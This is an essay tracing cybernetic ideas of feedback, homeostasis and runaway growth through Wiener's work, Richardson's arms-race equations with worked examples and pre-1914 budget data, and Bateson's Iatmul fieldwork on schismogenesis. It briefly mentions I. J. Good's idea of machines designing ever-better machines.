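# Runaway positive feedback as the cyberneticians' picture of danger, and its path to the intelligence explosion

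## Feedback, stability and runaway growth

Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in machines, living things and societies. It grew out of engineering work during the Second World War and took shape at meetings that the Josiah Macy Jr. Foundation hosted between 1944 and 1953. According to Heylighen and Joslyn's *Cybernetics and Second-Order Cybernetics* (2001), the meetings brought together mathematicians such as Norbert Wiener and John von Neumann, the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, and the anthropologists Gregory Bateson and Margaret Mead. Much of their discussion was about feedback. A system has feedback when a change in one part has effects that eventually act back on that part. Several of these writers, and others before and after them, used feedback to explain how arms races, quarrels and population crises could grow worse without anybody wanting them to. In 1965 the statistician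 I. J. Good predicted a similar process in computers, in which a machine good enough at designing machines would design a better one, which would design a better one still.

Positive feedback occurs when a change sets off effects that enlarge it. If two neighbours share a thin wall and each turns up the music to drown out the other's, the noise in both flats keeps rising. In negative feedback, the effects reduce the original change. A thermostat works this way, switching the heating on when a room gets too cold and off when it gets too warm. Cyberneticians also called positive feedback loops "deviation-amplifying" and negative ones "deviation-counteracting".

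In "positive feedback", "positive" refers to a sign and does not mean "good". In a loop with several links, the sign is the product of the links' signs. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) describes an amplifier with positive feedback, in which the part of the output that returns has the same sign as the original input, so it "adds to the input signals, it does not correct them".

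The American physiologist Walter Cannon coined the word homeostasis for the way a body keeps its inner conditions steady, and cyberneticians used it to mean keeping a variable within limits by negative feedback. Cannon chose the Greek word for "similar" rather than the one for "same" because the variable can move within its range, as Billman points out in *Homeostasis* (2020). In *Design for a Brain* (1952), Ashby worked through the example of blood sugar, which should stay between roughly 0.06 and 0.18 per cent. If it falls towards the lower limit, the adrenal glands release adrenaline, the liver turns its stores into glucose, and the animal gets hungry and looks for food. If it rises too far, the pancreas releases more insulin, the liver takes glucose out of the blood, and the kidneys excrete some of the surplus.

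### When a loop runs away

Whether the neighbours end up deafened depends on the loop gain, which is how large a change is after one trip round the loop, as a multiple of its starting size. Suppose the neighbour on the left turns the volume up by one notch. The neighbour on the right answers each extra notch with half a notch, and the one on the left then matches whatever comes through the wall. The gain is 0.5. The first notch brings back half a notch, then a quarter, then an eighth, and the volume on the left settles at two notches above where it began:

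1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + … = 1 / (1 − 0.5) = 2

Now put a more quarrelsome person on the right, who answers each notch with 1.1 notches. The returns are 1.1, then 1.21, then 1.33. After ten trips the left-hand volume is up by about 18.5 notches and after fifty by nearly 1,300, and nothing in the arithmetic will ever stop it. (At a gain of exactly 1 each trip adds one more notch. That too has no limit, but the climb is steady.)

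Positive feedback need not run away, although experts often write as if it must. Heylighen and Joslyn state that positive feedbacks "produce a runaway, explosive growth" which halts only when the resources run out. But in their own formula, the deviation at each step is *k* times the previous one, so it shrinks whenever *k* is between 0 and 1. Climate scientists routinely deal with positive feedback that does not run away. In an example from RealClimate, two feedbacks of one third each produce a large but finite increase, tripling the response to a disturbance, since 1 / (1 − 2/3) = 3.

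Runaway is growth of a deviation that continues until something outside the loop stops it or the system breaks. Ashby identified it with the vicious circle, in which each passage round the circuit enlarges even the smallest disturbance. He imagined a thermostat assembled with one part reversed, and remarked that no limit could be given to its later temperatures without considering other factors, such as the melting point of its solder. In practice, some such factor always sets a limit. Skeptical Science's *Does positive feedback necessarily mean runaway warming?* gives the example of a sound system, which squeals at its maximum output but does not explode.

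The gain can also change as the variable grows. It may fall, because amplifiers have a maximum setting and neighbours need to sleep before work. It may also rise, and then the equations can reach infinity at a finite date. Calling a process a runaway therefore means claiming that its gain stays at 1 or more over some stretch. Many arguments about runaway show only that the loop is positive, which does not establish this.

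### How a correcting loop fails

Negative feedback can also go wrong. Heylighen and Joslyn's formula describes negative feedback when *k* is negative. If *k* is −0.5, the correction overshoots the mark by half the original error, which is harmless because the error shrinks each time. At −1.1, each overshoot is larger than the error it was meant to correct, so the error keeps growing.

| Loop gain | Deviation on successive trips | What happens |
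|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 | fades |
| 1.1 | 1, 1.1, 1.21, 1.33 | runs away |
| −0.5 | 1, −0.5, 0.25, −0.125 | swings and fades |
| −1.1 | 1, −1.1, 1.21, −1.33 | swings wider and wider |

Feedback usually becomes unstable because the correction comes too late or is too strong. In *Cybernetics*, Wiener (1948) gave the example of a ship's steering engine. If the feedback is too abrupt, the rudder overshoots, and the correction makes it overshoot even further the other way, until the mechanism oscillates wildly, which engineers call hunting, and breaks down. A badly designed thermostat can make the temperature of a house oscillate in the same way.

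MIT OpenCourseWare's textbook chapter *Stability* describes a circuit in which an amplifier feeds three identical sluggish stages in a row, and the final output is subtracted from the input. Each stage halves a wave that repeats about every 3.6 seconds and delays it by a sixth of a cycle, so after all three the wave is an eighth of its size and half a cycle late. Its crests have become troughs, so subtracting it adds to the swing it should have cancelled. If the amplifier multiplies by 8, the wave comes back at full size and keeps itself going indefinitely. If it multiplies by 1, the swings die away, and if it multiplies by 64, they grow exponentially until some part of the circuit reaches its limit. Lower amplification also corrects less of any steady error. An amplification of 1 leaves half the error in place, while 7 leaves only an eighth but is close to the level at which the wave sustains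 itself.

Positive feedback is therefore not the same as instability. A positive loop with a gain of 0.5 is stable, while a negative loop with a strong, late correction is unstable. The engineers' vocabulary blurs this distinction a little. Rosenblueth and colleagues describe badly damped feedback as becoming "positive instead of negative for certain frequencies of oscillation". This is exact, since at those frequencies the correction arrives late enough to push the system in the direction it is already swinging, but the same loop still adds heat in response to a steady chill. The two failures also look quite different from outside, since the neighbours' volume only rises while the rudder swings from side to side.

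### Purpose as negative feedback

Oscillation led Wiener to study purpose. During the war he and the engineer Julian Bigelow worked on a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it. The device was not a success, as Pickering notes in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, but it set Wiener thinking about systems that act to close the gap between the present state of affairs and an intended one. He and Bigelow suspected that voluntary movement works this way. When someone reaches for a pencil, the hand moves to reduce the remaining distance, without the person commanding particular muscles. If that was right, there ought to be an illness in which the correction overshoots, and they asked the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth whether he knew of one. He at once named purpose tremor, which often results from injury to the cerebellum. A patient with this condition seems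 well at rest, but when the patient tries to bring a glass of water to the mouth, the hand swings more and more widely until the water spills.

The three published their paper in 1943, and Mead later called it "the first great paper on cybernetics" in an interview quoted in Gaian Systems' *Organism and Artifact*. The paper classifies behaviour by what an observer can see from outside, regardless of what the object is made of. Behaviour is purposeful if one may interpret it as directed to a goal, which is a final condition in which the object stands in a definite relation, in space or time, to some other object or event. A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism meets this definition, but a clock and a gun do not. People make clocks for a purpose, but a clock's movement is not directed to any final condition, and one can fire a gun at random.

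The paper then takes the step that mattered most for later writers, proposing that all purposeful behaviour "may be considered to require negative feed-back", because reaching a goal takes signals from the goal at some time. This is a little inconsistent with a passage a few lines later, which allows for purposeful acts that run without feedback once they have begun, such as a snake's strike at a frog, which is too quick for the snake to adjust. The paper reserves "teleological" for behaviour controlled by the remaining error, so the old word for explanation by ends now described something an engineer could build.

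It also made a goal-seeker look much like a stabiliser, because both reduce a difference. Ashby made the same connection starting from stability. He argued that any stable system returns to its resting state after a disturbance, and that this may as well be called goal-seeking. In this sense, a pendulum seeks the centre. He defined adaptive behaviour as behaviour that keeps an animal's essential variables within physiological limits. To demonstrate the idea, he built the homeostat, a machine whose only purpose was to regain stability. As Haug describes it in *The Thinking Machine* (2016), it consisted of four linked units, each with a vane dipping into a trough of water. When one vane was pushed, all four began to move, and the units then stepped through random settings until they reached a combination that let them come to rest.

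In cybernetic theory, a goal-seeking system reduces its distance from its goal, whether or not the goal is a good one. Examples like these could easily lead readers to think, mistakenly, that a system with a goal keeps itself within bounds and that the danger comes from amplification when the correcting loops fail. Heylighen and Joslyn add that a goal may be a moving target, a rate of increase, or as much as possible of something, and that suppressing deviation then means constant change. A firm that corrects every shortfall from ten per cent annual growth uses negative feedback, yet its size grows exponentially.

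### Two accounts of danger

The neighbours illustrate the loop account of danger, in which harm comes from the way the parts of a system amplify each other, whatever their individual goals. The torpedo illustrates the goal account, in which harm comes from an agent or machine that pursues the wrong goal effectively.

The neighbours are a slightly impure example of the first, since each wants to be louder than the other and they cannot both succeed. *Deviation Amplifying Feedback*, Krippendorff's entry in Principia Cybernetica Web, gives a cleaner one. Two countries both want peace, but each has a kernel of distrust about the other's willingness to accept the balance of power. Each therefore builds somewhat stronger weapons, and the build-up continues, seemingly without end. Ashby gave the general principle that we cannot infer whether two systems will be stable once joined from knowing that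 each is stable alone. Stability is a property of the whole system, so someone who inspected either country alone would find only a reasonable government keeping its defences adequate.

The torpedo is a sufficient example for the goal account. It is not in an escalating exchange with another system, and its feedback is negative. The better that feedback works, for example through better damping, the more dangerous the torpedo is to a ship. Rosenblueth and Wiener gave an even simpler example in 1950, in a passage that Living Control Systems quotes. A car follows a man along a road with the clear purpose of running him down, and either a driver or a mechanism may be steering.

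Real cases can involve both a runaway loop and a bad goal, because what the parties want helps to set the gain. But the two problems need different remedies. The remedy for a runaway loop is to lower the gain, cut a link or add a counteracting loop, which can leave everyone's aims unchanged. The remedy for a bad goal is to change it or to keep the means of stopping whatever pursues it. If every party had decent aims and carried them out competently, the danger from bad goals would be mostly gone, but all of the danger from a runaway loop might remain.

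In a common version of the history, the cyberneticians feared amplifying loops, and the fear of machines that pursue the wrong goal came later, from other people. Passages in which a cybernetician names a danger and traces it to amplification would support this version, especially if the writer adds that nobody intended the result. So would long discussions of purposeful machines that show no concern about the choice of purpose. Warnings that a machine or an institution might do exactly what its makers told it to do, with terrible results, would count against it. These warnings would matter more as a recurring theme in a leading figure's work than as a single remark in a footnote. Praise for amplification would also count against it, since it is hard to fear a process one recommends. Complaints about slow or excessive correction would not count either way, because they concern badly tuned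 negative feedback.

To tell whether later writers on AI got the idea from cybernetics, we need evidence beyond the resemblance, such as a citation, a letter or a shared meeting. Two people can draw the same loop without having heard of each other. Anyone can notice a vicious circle, and engineers knew positive feedback from their amplifiers before the word "cybernetics" existed.

The 1943 paper lends the claim a little support. Every failure in it is a failure to reach a goal: the light-seeking machine misses its light, and the patient spills the water. The torpedo is an example of purpose, and the paper expresses no concern about what it hits. The 1950 car example is weak evidence against the claim. Rosenblueth and Wiener seem to have used it to argue that the same analysis fits the driver and the mechanism, and they could have made that argument with a car on an ordinary trip.

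## Richardson's equations for arms races, 1919 to 1939

Lewis Fry Richardson (1881–1953), a British physicist, began describing the causes of war in equations more than twenty years before "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943). He was a Quaker and a pacifist, and much of his work was in meteorology, where he devised a way to forecast the weather by calculation. During the First World War he left the Meteorological Office for the Friends' Ambulance Unit, which served with a French infantry division. He returned after the war but resigned again in 1920, when the Air Ministry took over the office. In 1940, as Watson recounts in *Lewis Fry Richardson* (2026), he turned down a professorship in meteorology because it would have distracted him from studying war.

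Richardson worked on the theory whenever his ambulance corps had a rest. A friend in the unit, quoted in Nautilus, remembered Richardson telling him "let x be the will to hate", and added, "It beat me!" The result was *Mathematical Psychology of War* (1919). According to Google Arts & Culture, Richardson published 300 copies himself and dedicated the work to his unit.

Richardson took a degree in psychology in the 1920s and described his equations in a letter to *Nature* in 1935. He published the complete theory in *Generalized foreign politics* (1939), a 91-page book that appeared just before the Second World War. A longer treatment, *Arms and Insecurity*, came out on microfilm in the late 1940s. It found a wide readership only in 1960, seven years after his death, as a book edited by Nicolas Rashevsky and Ernesto Trucco.

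The idea behind the equations was not new. Lord Grey, the Foreign Secretary who took Britain into the war in 1914, wrote afterwards that "Great armaments lead inevitably to war", and Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, notes that Richardson cited him. Richardson's equations added a way to work out how strong the mutual reaction has to be before armaments grow without limit.

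### The two equations

Let *x* be the level of arms in country A and *y* the level in country B. Richardson's equations are:

dx/dt = ky − αx + g

dy/dt = lx − βy + h

dx/dt is the rate at which A's arms are growing. The term *ky* is A's reaction to B's arms, and Richardson called *k* a defence coefficient. If *k* is 0.1 a year, A adds one unit of arms a year for every ten units that B holds. The term −α*x* reduces A's growth and represents the fatigue and expense of keeping up defences, which weigh more heavily the more arms A already has. The constant *g* is A's grievance, the rate at which A's arms would change if neither side had any. It is positive when A is dissatisfied with the state of affairs and negative when A is contented. For country B, *l*, β and *h* have the same meanings as *k*, α and *g*.

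The countries have no names because, as Richardson explained in a letter to *Nature* in 1951, he supposed the motives to be "common to mankind", although the numbers might differ from nation to nation. (He also wrote a form of the equations for rivalry, in which each side reacts to the gap between the two levels, and which Bateson later took up.)

If both countries scrap all their weapons but keep their grievances, A immediately begins to rearm at the rate *g* and B at the rate *h*. Richardson concluded that mutual disarmament without satisfaction cannot last. Disarmament by one country alone usually cannot last either. If B gives up its weapons while A keeps its own, B's fear of A, represented by the term *lx*, leads it to rearm unless B is contented enough to outweigh that fear.

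### Where the arms settle

The arms stop changing when both right-hand sides are zero, so that α*x* = *ky* + *g* and β*y* = *lx* + *h*. Solving the equation for *y* and putting the answer into the one for *x* gives the point of balance:

x₀ = (βg + kh) / (αβ − kl)

y₀ = (αh + lg) / (αβ − kl)

The equations have one balance point unless αβ and *kl* are equal. But the balance may be unstable, like that of a pencil standing on its tip, so it matters whether the arms return to this point after a disturbance.

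The loop gain gives the answer. Suppose A adds one unit of arms and holds it. B's arms will rise until the extra cost matches the extra fear, which happens at *l*/β units. A's answer to those would be *k*/α times as large, or *kl*/αβ units in all. This is the gain for one trip round the loop, and it is below 1 when

αβ > kl

In words, the arms settle if the product of the two restraints exceeds the product of the two fears. The full algebra gives the same condition. Small deviations from the balance grow or shrink at rates λ that satisfy λ² + (α + β)λ + (αβ − kl) = 0, and the solutions are

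λ = ½ [−(α + β) ± √((α − β)² + 4kl)]

The quantity under the root is positive, so the rates are real numbers and the arms do not oscillate as Wiener's rudder did. The rate with the minus sign in front of the root is always negative. The rate with the plus sign is negative if αβ is greater than *kl*. If αβ is smaller, that rate is positive and the arms grow exponentially.

The grievances *g* and *h* do not appear in this condition. They help determine where the balance lies, but its stability depends only on the reactions and the costs.

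In an example with two identical countries, *k* = *l* = 0.1, α = β = 0.2 and *g* = *h* = 1. If neither feared the other, each would stop at *g*/α = 5 units. With fear, each also adds half of whatever the other has, so the level is 5 + 2.5 + 1.25 + … = 10. The formula gives the same level, (0.2 + 0.1) / (0.04 − 0.01) = 10. Mutual fear has doubled each country's level of arms without causing a runaway.

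If *k* and *l* rise to 0.3 and everything else stays the same, the loop gain goes from 0.25 to 2.25. The formula now gives a balance point of minus 10, and countries that start with no arms keep moving away from it. They have 17 units each after ten years, 191 after thirty and nearly 1,500 after fifty. Nothing in the equations slows them down, because the costs rise in proportion to the arms and the fear rises faster.

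### Contented countries that still race

Keep the strong fear of 0.3, but make both countries contented, with *g* = *h* = −1. The point of balance is now at plus 10, and it is unstable. As long as the two countries have equal arms, their equation reduces to

dx/dt = 0.1(x − 10)

If both start at 11, their arms grow. If both start at 9, they disarm, and reach zero after about 23 years.

| Fear (*k* = *l*) | Grievance (*g* = *h*) | Start | 10 years | 30 years | 50 years |
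|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 6.3 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0 | 17.2 | 190.9 | 1,474 |
| 0.3 | −1 | 11 | 12.7 | 30.1 | 158.4 |
| 0.3 | −1 | 9 | 7.3 | −10.1 | −138.4 |

The pair that starts at 11 is close to a pure case of the loop account of danger. Neither country has an aggressive aim, and either would run down its weapons if the other did not exist. They race because each started with slightly too many weapons. Richardson thought this situation was common. He wrote, as a personal opinion, that "much of what is blamed as aggressive intentions" is "really only defensiveness" (quoted in the lecture notes *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology*). The equations show only that this could be true, and that an outsider who sees a country's arms rising cannot easily tell a large *g* from a large *k*.

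What the countries want still makes some difference. If the two countries at 11 were a little more contented, with *g* = *h* = −1.2, the unstable balance would move up to 12 and they would disarm. But goodwill helps only countries near that balance, and a sudden scare could put them back above it. Bringing *k* and *l* below 0.2 would end the runaway from any starting point.

The negative numbers in the last row of the table need an interpretation, since a country cannot have a negative number of guns. In his 1935 letter Richardson had described *x* as preparedness for war. Richardson (1938), in *The Arms Race of 1909–13*, changed this to threats minus co-operation, counting trade, travel and correspondence as co-operation. In the model, a pair of countries below the line therefore disarms and then co-operates more and more without limit, which is no more realistic than armament without limit.

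### People who did not stop to think

Richardson did not believe that governments had to behave like this. He wrote that the equations describe "what people would do if they did not stop to think". Rapoport, in the encyclopedia entry *Richardson, Lewis Fry*, explains that Richardson deliberately left out strategy and prudence to get a crude but manageable model that others could refine. On this reading, the equations are a warning, and people who notice what they are doing can change the coefficients.

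Thinking may not be enough to prevent an arms race. The main alternative to Richardson's model is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by arming whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither armed. The players think through their choices and still arm. In 1975 the economist Michael Intriligator derived equations of Richardson's type from the strategies of two governments, each trying to do as well as possible in a nuclear war. A careful government might therefore behave much like a thoughtless one if the same reactions serve its interests.

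The parties at the other extreme are animal lineages, which cannot think about the race at all. In 1979 the biologists Richard Dawkins and John Krebs wrote about arms races between foxes and rabbits, in which better hunters favour the evolution of better escapers and vice versa, possibly leading to "an unstable runaway escalation". Smith points out that Dawkins and Krebs had a very similar process in mind but did not cite Richardson, so the resemblance is not evidence of influence.

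### Third countries and slow governments

A third country can destabilize a stable pair. Suppose that each of three countries has a fatigue coefficient of 0.2 and reacts to each of the others with a coefficient of 0.12. Any two of them alone would reach a stable level of arms, because 0.12 is less than 0.2. With all three, each country reacts to two rivals, so its total reaction is 0.24, which exceeds 0.2, and arms grow without limit. Richardson found this result, which is an instance of Ashby's later principle that joining stable systems can produce an unstable one.

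Delay is another complication. The original equations assume that each country reacts at once to the present level of arms, whereas real governments have to gather intelligence, debate the budget and build the factories. Faria and Martynyuk (2026), in *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries*, studied a version in which both countries respond to the levels of some time ago. Even when αβ is greater than *kl*, the balance becomes unstable once the delay reaches

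τ = π / (4(αβ − kl)) × [(α + β) − √((α + β)² − 4(αβ − kl))]

For the two countries that settled at 10 units, this comes to about 5.2 years. An earlier calculation by another author gave a limit three times too high.

Faria and Martynyuk conclude that beyond some reaction time peace is impossible, even if both sides desire it. Their algebra doesn't support so strong a conclusion. In the example, a delay above 5.2 years makes the countries swing in opposite directions, in waves of about 21 years that slowly widen. This is the rudder's problem of late correction, rather than both sides' arms rising together. It also depends on the assumption that each government responds late to its own costs. If each country responds to those at once and is slow only in reacting to its rival, a pair with αβ greater than *kl* stays stable however long the delay.

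### The budgets of 1909 to 1913

Richardson tested his equations on the years before the First World War, with France and Russia on one side and Germany and Austria-Hungary on the other. *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology* gives their defence budgets, in millions of pounds:

| Year | France | Russia | Germany | Austria-Hungary | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1909 | 48.6 | 66.7 | 63.1 | 20.8 | 199.2 |
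| 1910 | 50.9 | 68.5 | 62.0 | 23.4 | 204.8 |
| 1911 | 57.1 | 70.7 | 62.5 | 24.6 | 214.9 |
| 1912 | 63.2 | 81.8 | 68.2 | 25.5 | 238.7 |
| 1913 | 74.7 | 92.0 | 95.4 | 26.9 | 289.0 |

The two alliances were of similar size, so he assumed that they had the same coefficients, with *k* = *l* and α = β. Adding the two equations then gives

d(x + y)/dt = (k − α)(x + y) + g + h

He also assumed that co-operation between the alliances stayed constant. If all this is right, a graph of the yearly increase in the total budget against the total itself should be a straight line, and its slope should be *k* − α. Between 1909 and 1910, for instance, the total rose by 5.6, and the average of the two years was 202.0. The five budgets yield four points of this kind:

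| Years | Average total (£ million) | Increase (£ million a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 1909–10 | 202.0 | 5.6 |
| 1910–11 | 209.85 | 10.1 |
| 1911–12 | 226.8 | 23.8 |
| 1912–13 | 263.85 | 50.3 |

The points lie almost exactly on a line with a slope of about 0.73 a year. The line meets the horizontal axis near £195 million, the level of spending at which the increase would have been zero. The slope is positive, so *k* is larger than α and the balance was unstable. In this model, the excess over £195 million slightly more than doubles every year. The actual excess was about £4 million in 1909 and £94 million in 1913.

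In a passage that Futility Closet's *The Tipping Point* (2016) reproduces, Richardson called the fit "marvelously good" and said he had been incredulous about it ever since he first drew the diagram. He concluded that foreign politics had then been somewhere between "the predictability of the moon and the freedom of an unmarried young man". By his estimate, the goodwill between the alliances would have offset at most £194 million of spending. They spent £199 million in 1909, "and so began an arms race which led to World War I". If so, a slightly smaller budget or a little more trade might have tipped Europe towards co-operation.

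Four points are weak evidence for this. A straight line accounts for 99.9 per cent of the variation in them, but they are not independent, because the budgets for 1910, 1911 and 1912 each help to determine two points. The last point lies far from the others and strongly influences the slope, and more than half of the one-year increase behind it came from Germany. The supposed point of balance lies below every total in the data, so the data include no observations of the four countries near it. Rapoport also thought the test unimpressive, because the model has many adjustable coefficients and there are so few data points.

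A deeper problem is that the graph combines the two alliances' budgets into one total, so it cannot show who was reacting to whom. If each alliance had ignored the other, and its spending had grown because the arms it already had made it want more, the total could have followed exactly the same line.

Subtracting one equation from the other gives a separate test, because the gap between the alliances should then follow

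d(x − y)/dt = −(k + α)(x − y) + g − h

The minus sign means that the gap should approach a fixed size in smaller and smaller steps. In the budgets above, the Franco-Russian lead grew by £2.6 million, then £6.7 million, then £10.6 million, and then shrank by £6.9 million. This looks nothing like the prediction, although four steps are too few to refute or confirm a model. Wagner, Perkins and Taagepera (1975), in *Complete Solution to Richardson's Arms Race Equations*, were kinder to the model. They complained that researchers usually tested only the sum and ignored the difference, and they solved the equations without Richardson's simplifications. They found that his figures for 1907 to 1914 agreed with the arms race model, but that a simpler model of self-stimulation could explain them too.

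### What later tests found

Economists call this an identification problem, meaning that different processes would produce similar data. Two countries' budgets may grow together because each country is responding to the other, because each has a powerful arms industry, or because both fear a third country. The German peace researcher Dieter Senghaas took the arms-industry explanation furthest. He argued in 1990 that national armaments policy drives itself from within, and that the history of particular weapons shows the action-reaction scheme to be "highly dubious, if not completely false".

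One way to test Richardson's equations is to estimate each country's equation separately and see whether the rival's arms help to predict its spending. But last year's budget usually predicts this year's so well that little remains for the rival's arms to explain. The results can also change with the exchange rate or with whether arms are measured in money or warheads. The meaning of α is uncertain too. Richardson took it for fatigue, but it could also measure bureaucratic inertia or how fast a country moves towards the level of arms it wants. Smith warns that a researcher with this much freedom can keep searching until some version of the equations confirms what he or she already believed. Smith also reports that most surveys find only limited evidence for stable equations of Richardson's type.

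India and Pakistan were for a time one of the better cases for Richardson's equations. In *The Econometrics of Military Arms Races* (Dunne and Smith, 2007), the two countries' military spending from 1962 to 1997 fits a fairly stable pattern of action and reaction, which then seems to break down at about the time both became nuclear powers. Even the earlier period is open to dispute, since the Carnegie Endowment (2012) found that studies of the two countries' spending disagreed on whether there was a race. Dunne and Smith conclude more generally that the coefficients in an arms race are unlikely to stay constant. If so, a pair of countries could pass from stability to runaway, or back, without any sign of it in the equations fitted to their past.

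More recently, Jakobsen and Halvorsen (2018) found that states in general have adjusted their military budgets to changes in their neighbours' military capacity throughout the period since the Cold War. They found virtuous circles as well as vicious ones. This is a good reason to think that *k* and *l* are usually above zero, but it does not show that *kl* is greater than αβ, which a runaway would require.

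### From arms races to war

Even a real runaway in weapons need not end in fighting. Scott Gates and colleagues, quoted by Smith, observe that nothing in the equations represents a decision to use force. Richardson took arms growing towards infinity to mean war, but one critic replied that bankruptcy was a more natural interpretation. Richardson answered that he knew of no state that an arms race had bankrupted, and that the strain of mutual threats can become so great that people feel relief when war breaks out. This explanation is plausible, but neither it nor the equations predict when war will start.

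Richardson's historical survey gave the idea modest support. Historians mentioned an arms race in connection with only 10 of the 84 wars he considered between 1820 and 1929, though he suspected they had missed some because few looked at the statistics. He also thought the dangerous races were those in which the yearly increase itself kept growing, as it did from 1909 to 1913. Later researchers have mostly measured how fast arms were rising, not whether the rise was speeding up, so this part of the theory remains largely untested.

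In 1979 the political scientist Michael Wallace argued that arms races were very likely to lead to war, and other researchers soon criticised his methods and his choice of cases. Researchers have since roughly agreed that arms races are dangerous in some circumstances, but they still dispute whether arms races help to cause wars or are only a symptom of the hostility that does.

The First World War is a disputed example of an arms race causing a war. The historian Hew Strachan, in a discussion published by the U.S. Army War College, denies that the naval race between Britain and Germany caused it. Richardson's graph cannot settle that argument because Britain is not among its four countries.

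## Bateson on escalating rivalry and submission, 1935 to 1949

In 1935, the year of Richardson's letter to *Nature*, the anthropologist Gregory Bateson published "Culture Contact and Schismogenesis", an article on how relations between groups break down. He had lived among the Iatmul, a people on the Sepik River in New Guinea, and wanted a better way to study what happens when two groups with different customs meet. The groups may merge, one may wipe out the other, or both may live side by side in some kind of balance. Bateson thought he would learn most from the balance, since the forces at work in it were probably the same ones that drive change when it fails. He therefore also counted everyday dealings between men and women, old and young, or aristocrats and commoners as contact. The article appears in his collected essays, *Steps to an Ecology of Mind* (1972).

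Schismogenesis means the making of a split. In *Naven* (1936), his book about the Iatmul, Bateson defined it as "differentiation in the norms of individual behaviour resulting from cumulative interaction between individuals". The interaction is cumulative because A reacts to B, B reacts to A's reaction, and the relationship can keep changing without outside influence. Bateson remarked in 1978 that billiard balls "do not respond to each other's responses" (quoted in the reference article *Gregory Bateson*).

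If boasting is the accepted reply to boasting, each group drives the other to boast more, and unless something restrains them they end in open hostility. Bateson called this symmetrical schismogenesis, because both sides do the same thing. In complementary schismogenesis, the two sides do different things that encourage each other. If one group asserts itself and the other submits, the submission invites more assertion, which invites more submission. Showing off and admiring can also form such a pair, as can caregiving and feebleness. Bateson expected the members of both groups to develop lopsided personalities and eventually to hate each other.

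Some relationships do not escalate. If group A sometimes sells sago (a starch from palm trees) to group B and sometimes buys it from B, each sale is lopsided but the roles even out. Bateson called this pattern reciprocal. If A always sold sago and B always sold fish, he classed the relationship as complementary, although he thought it might still be steady because each group would need the other.

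The effect of an act also depends on how people understand it. When A gives B a present, A may see it as a triumph for the giver, which can start a contest in giving. B may see it as a triumph for the receiver, which moves the two toward a kind of commercial rivalry. Or both may see it as a friendly gesture, and repeating it will bring them closer together. An observer who recorded only the presents could not tell which of these loops was running.

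### Boasting and bullying among the Iatmul

The Iatmul had no chiefs, and the men valued pride, harshness and display. Bateson thought that the women's admiration encouraged the men to perform, and that the performances drew the women together as an audience. The initiation of boys combined both kinds of schismogenesis. The initiators cut the boys' backs, bullied them and called them "wives", and he believed the boys' submissive role made the men harsher still. Two rival groups of initiators, working on opposite sides of the ceremonial house, also competed in roughness.

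During one initiation, the men had already treated the boys so severely that they kept postponing *tshimangka* ("the fish"), a rite of very hard slapping. When time ran short, one group's spokesman suggested leaving it out. The other group taunted his group, saying it was afraid to see how brutally its rivals would perform the rite. His group carried it out at once. While the boys were still spitting blood, the same spokesman assured Bateson that his men had been extra violent because of the taunt.

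The rivals' jeers turned a proposal for leniency into more violence, which is good evidence of a positive loop but not of a runaway. Bateson thought the rivalry between the two groups was stable, even though they brawled continually.

Bateson had much less evidence of escalation between the men and the women. The only detail he could offer was that men harshly caricatured widows' laments, and he did not know how the widows reacted, so he had seen only half of the loop. He also expected each side's behaviour to follow an exponential curve but had no measurements to plot, and he described the facts he had collected in New Guinea as "very meagre". Few readers took up the idea at first. Thomassen (2016), in *Schismogenesis and schismogenetic processes*, judges that the 1935 article made little impression, and Bateson recalled that *Naven* also drew little interest.

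### What might hold a rivalry back

Bateson noticed that his theory made it hard to see how any marriage could succeed. Something had to restrain schismogenesis, and he suggested that a little of one kind might steady the other. An English squire stands above his villagers in a complementary relationship that is not always comfortable. But if he and the villagers meet as rivals in a cricket match once a year, Bateson wrote, the game may have "a curiously disproportionate effect" on how they get on.

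Two groups may also unite around a shared loyalty, a common enemy or an impersonal trouble such as bad weather. A common enemy is a risky remedy, because the allies' relationship with the enemy can also escalate. Bateson thought reciprocal trade was at best a weak defence, since rivalry tends to destroy it. European nations were already cutting trade with one another to a minimum.

*Naven* adds several more restraints. A culture may set an upper limit even to the behaviour it admires. The people of one Iatmul village still resented Malenembuk, a warrior of about four generations earlier, for always doing the killing himself from the prow of the war canoe and leaving nobody for the others. A sudden change in a relationship can also help, as when illness turns a domineering marriage into one of nurse and patient, or when harsh men lapse into clowning. People in the middle ranks of a hierarchy,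 unlike those at the very top and bottom, can both submit to those above and give orders to those below, which may keep them from becoming too one-sided.

These were plausible guesses, and Bateson said that nobody had yet collected the material to demonstrate them. An upper limit reduces the loop gain as behaviour becomes extreme, while a common enemy adds a second loop, which may be worse than the first.

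Bateson saw both kinds of schismogenesis in the Europe of 1935. Symmetrical rivalry had made the nations "ready to fly at each other's throats", and complementary hostility was growing between the classes within each nation. In the new dictatorships, the dictator's associates were pushing him towards ever greater pride and assertiveness. Policymakers might become conscious of the process and co-operate to control it, but he thought this unlikely because anthropology and social psychology lacked the prestige to advise them.

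Bateson stated the loop account of danger clearly here, eleven years before the first Macy conference on feedback. His version goes further than Richardson's because it treats even the dictator's ambition as partly a product of other people's responses. The war that began in 1939 does not show that he was right about this, since a dictator who had wanted conquest from the start would also have caused a war.

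### Feedback as a missing idea

Bateson had described positive feedback without using the term. "I lacked the concept of negative feedback", he wrote of *Naven* in the foreword to his collected essays. In 1942, at a Macy Foundation meeting, he heard Warren McCulloch and Julian Bigelow talking excitedly about feedback. When he came home after the war, he asked the foundation for a conference on the subject and learned that it had just arranged one.

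That conference opened in New York on 8 March 1946, under the title "Feedback Mechanisms and Circular Causal Systems in Biological and Social Systems". According to the American Society for Cybernetics' *Summary*, Bateson spoke about the social sciences' need for sound theory and took his examples from his fieldwork. In September he organised a separate meeting where social scientists could hear Wiener and von Neumann. The group adopted the name "cybernetics" for its conferences only in March 1949.

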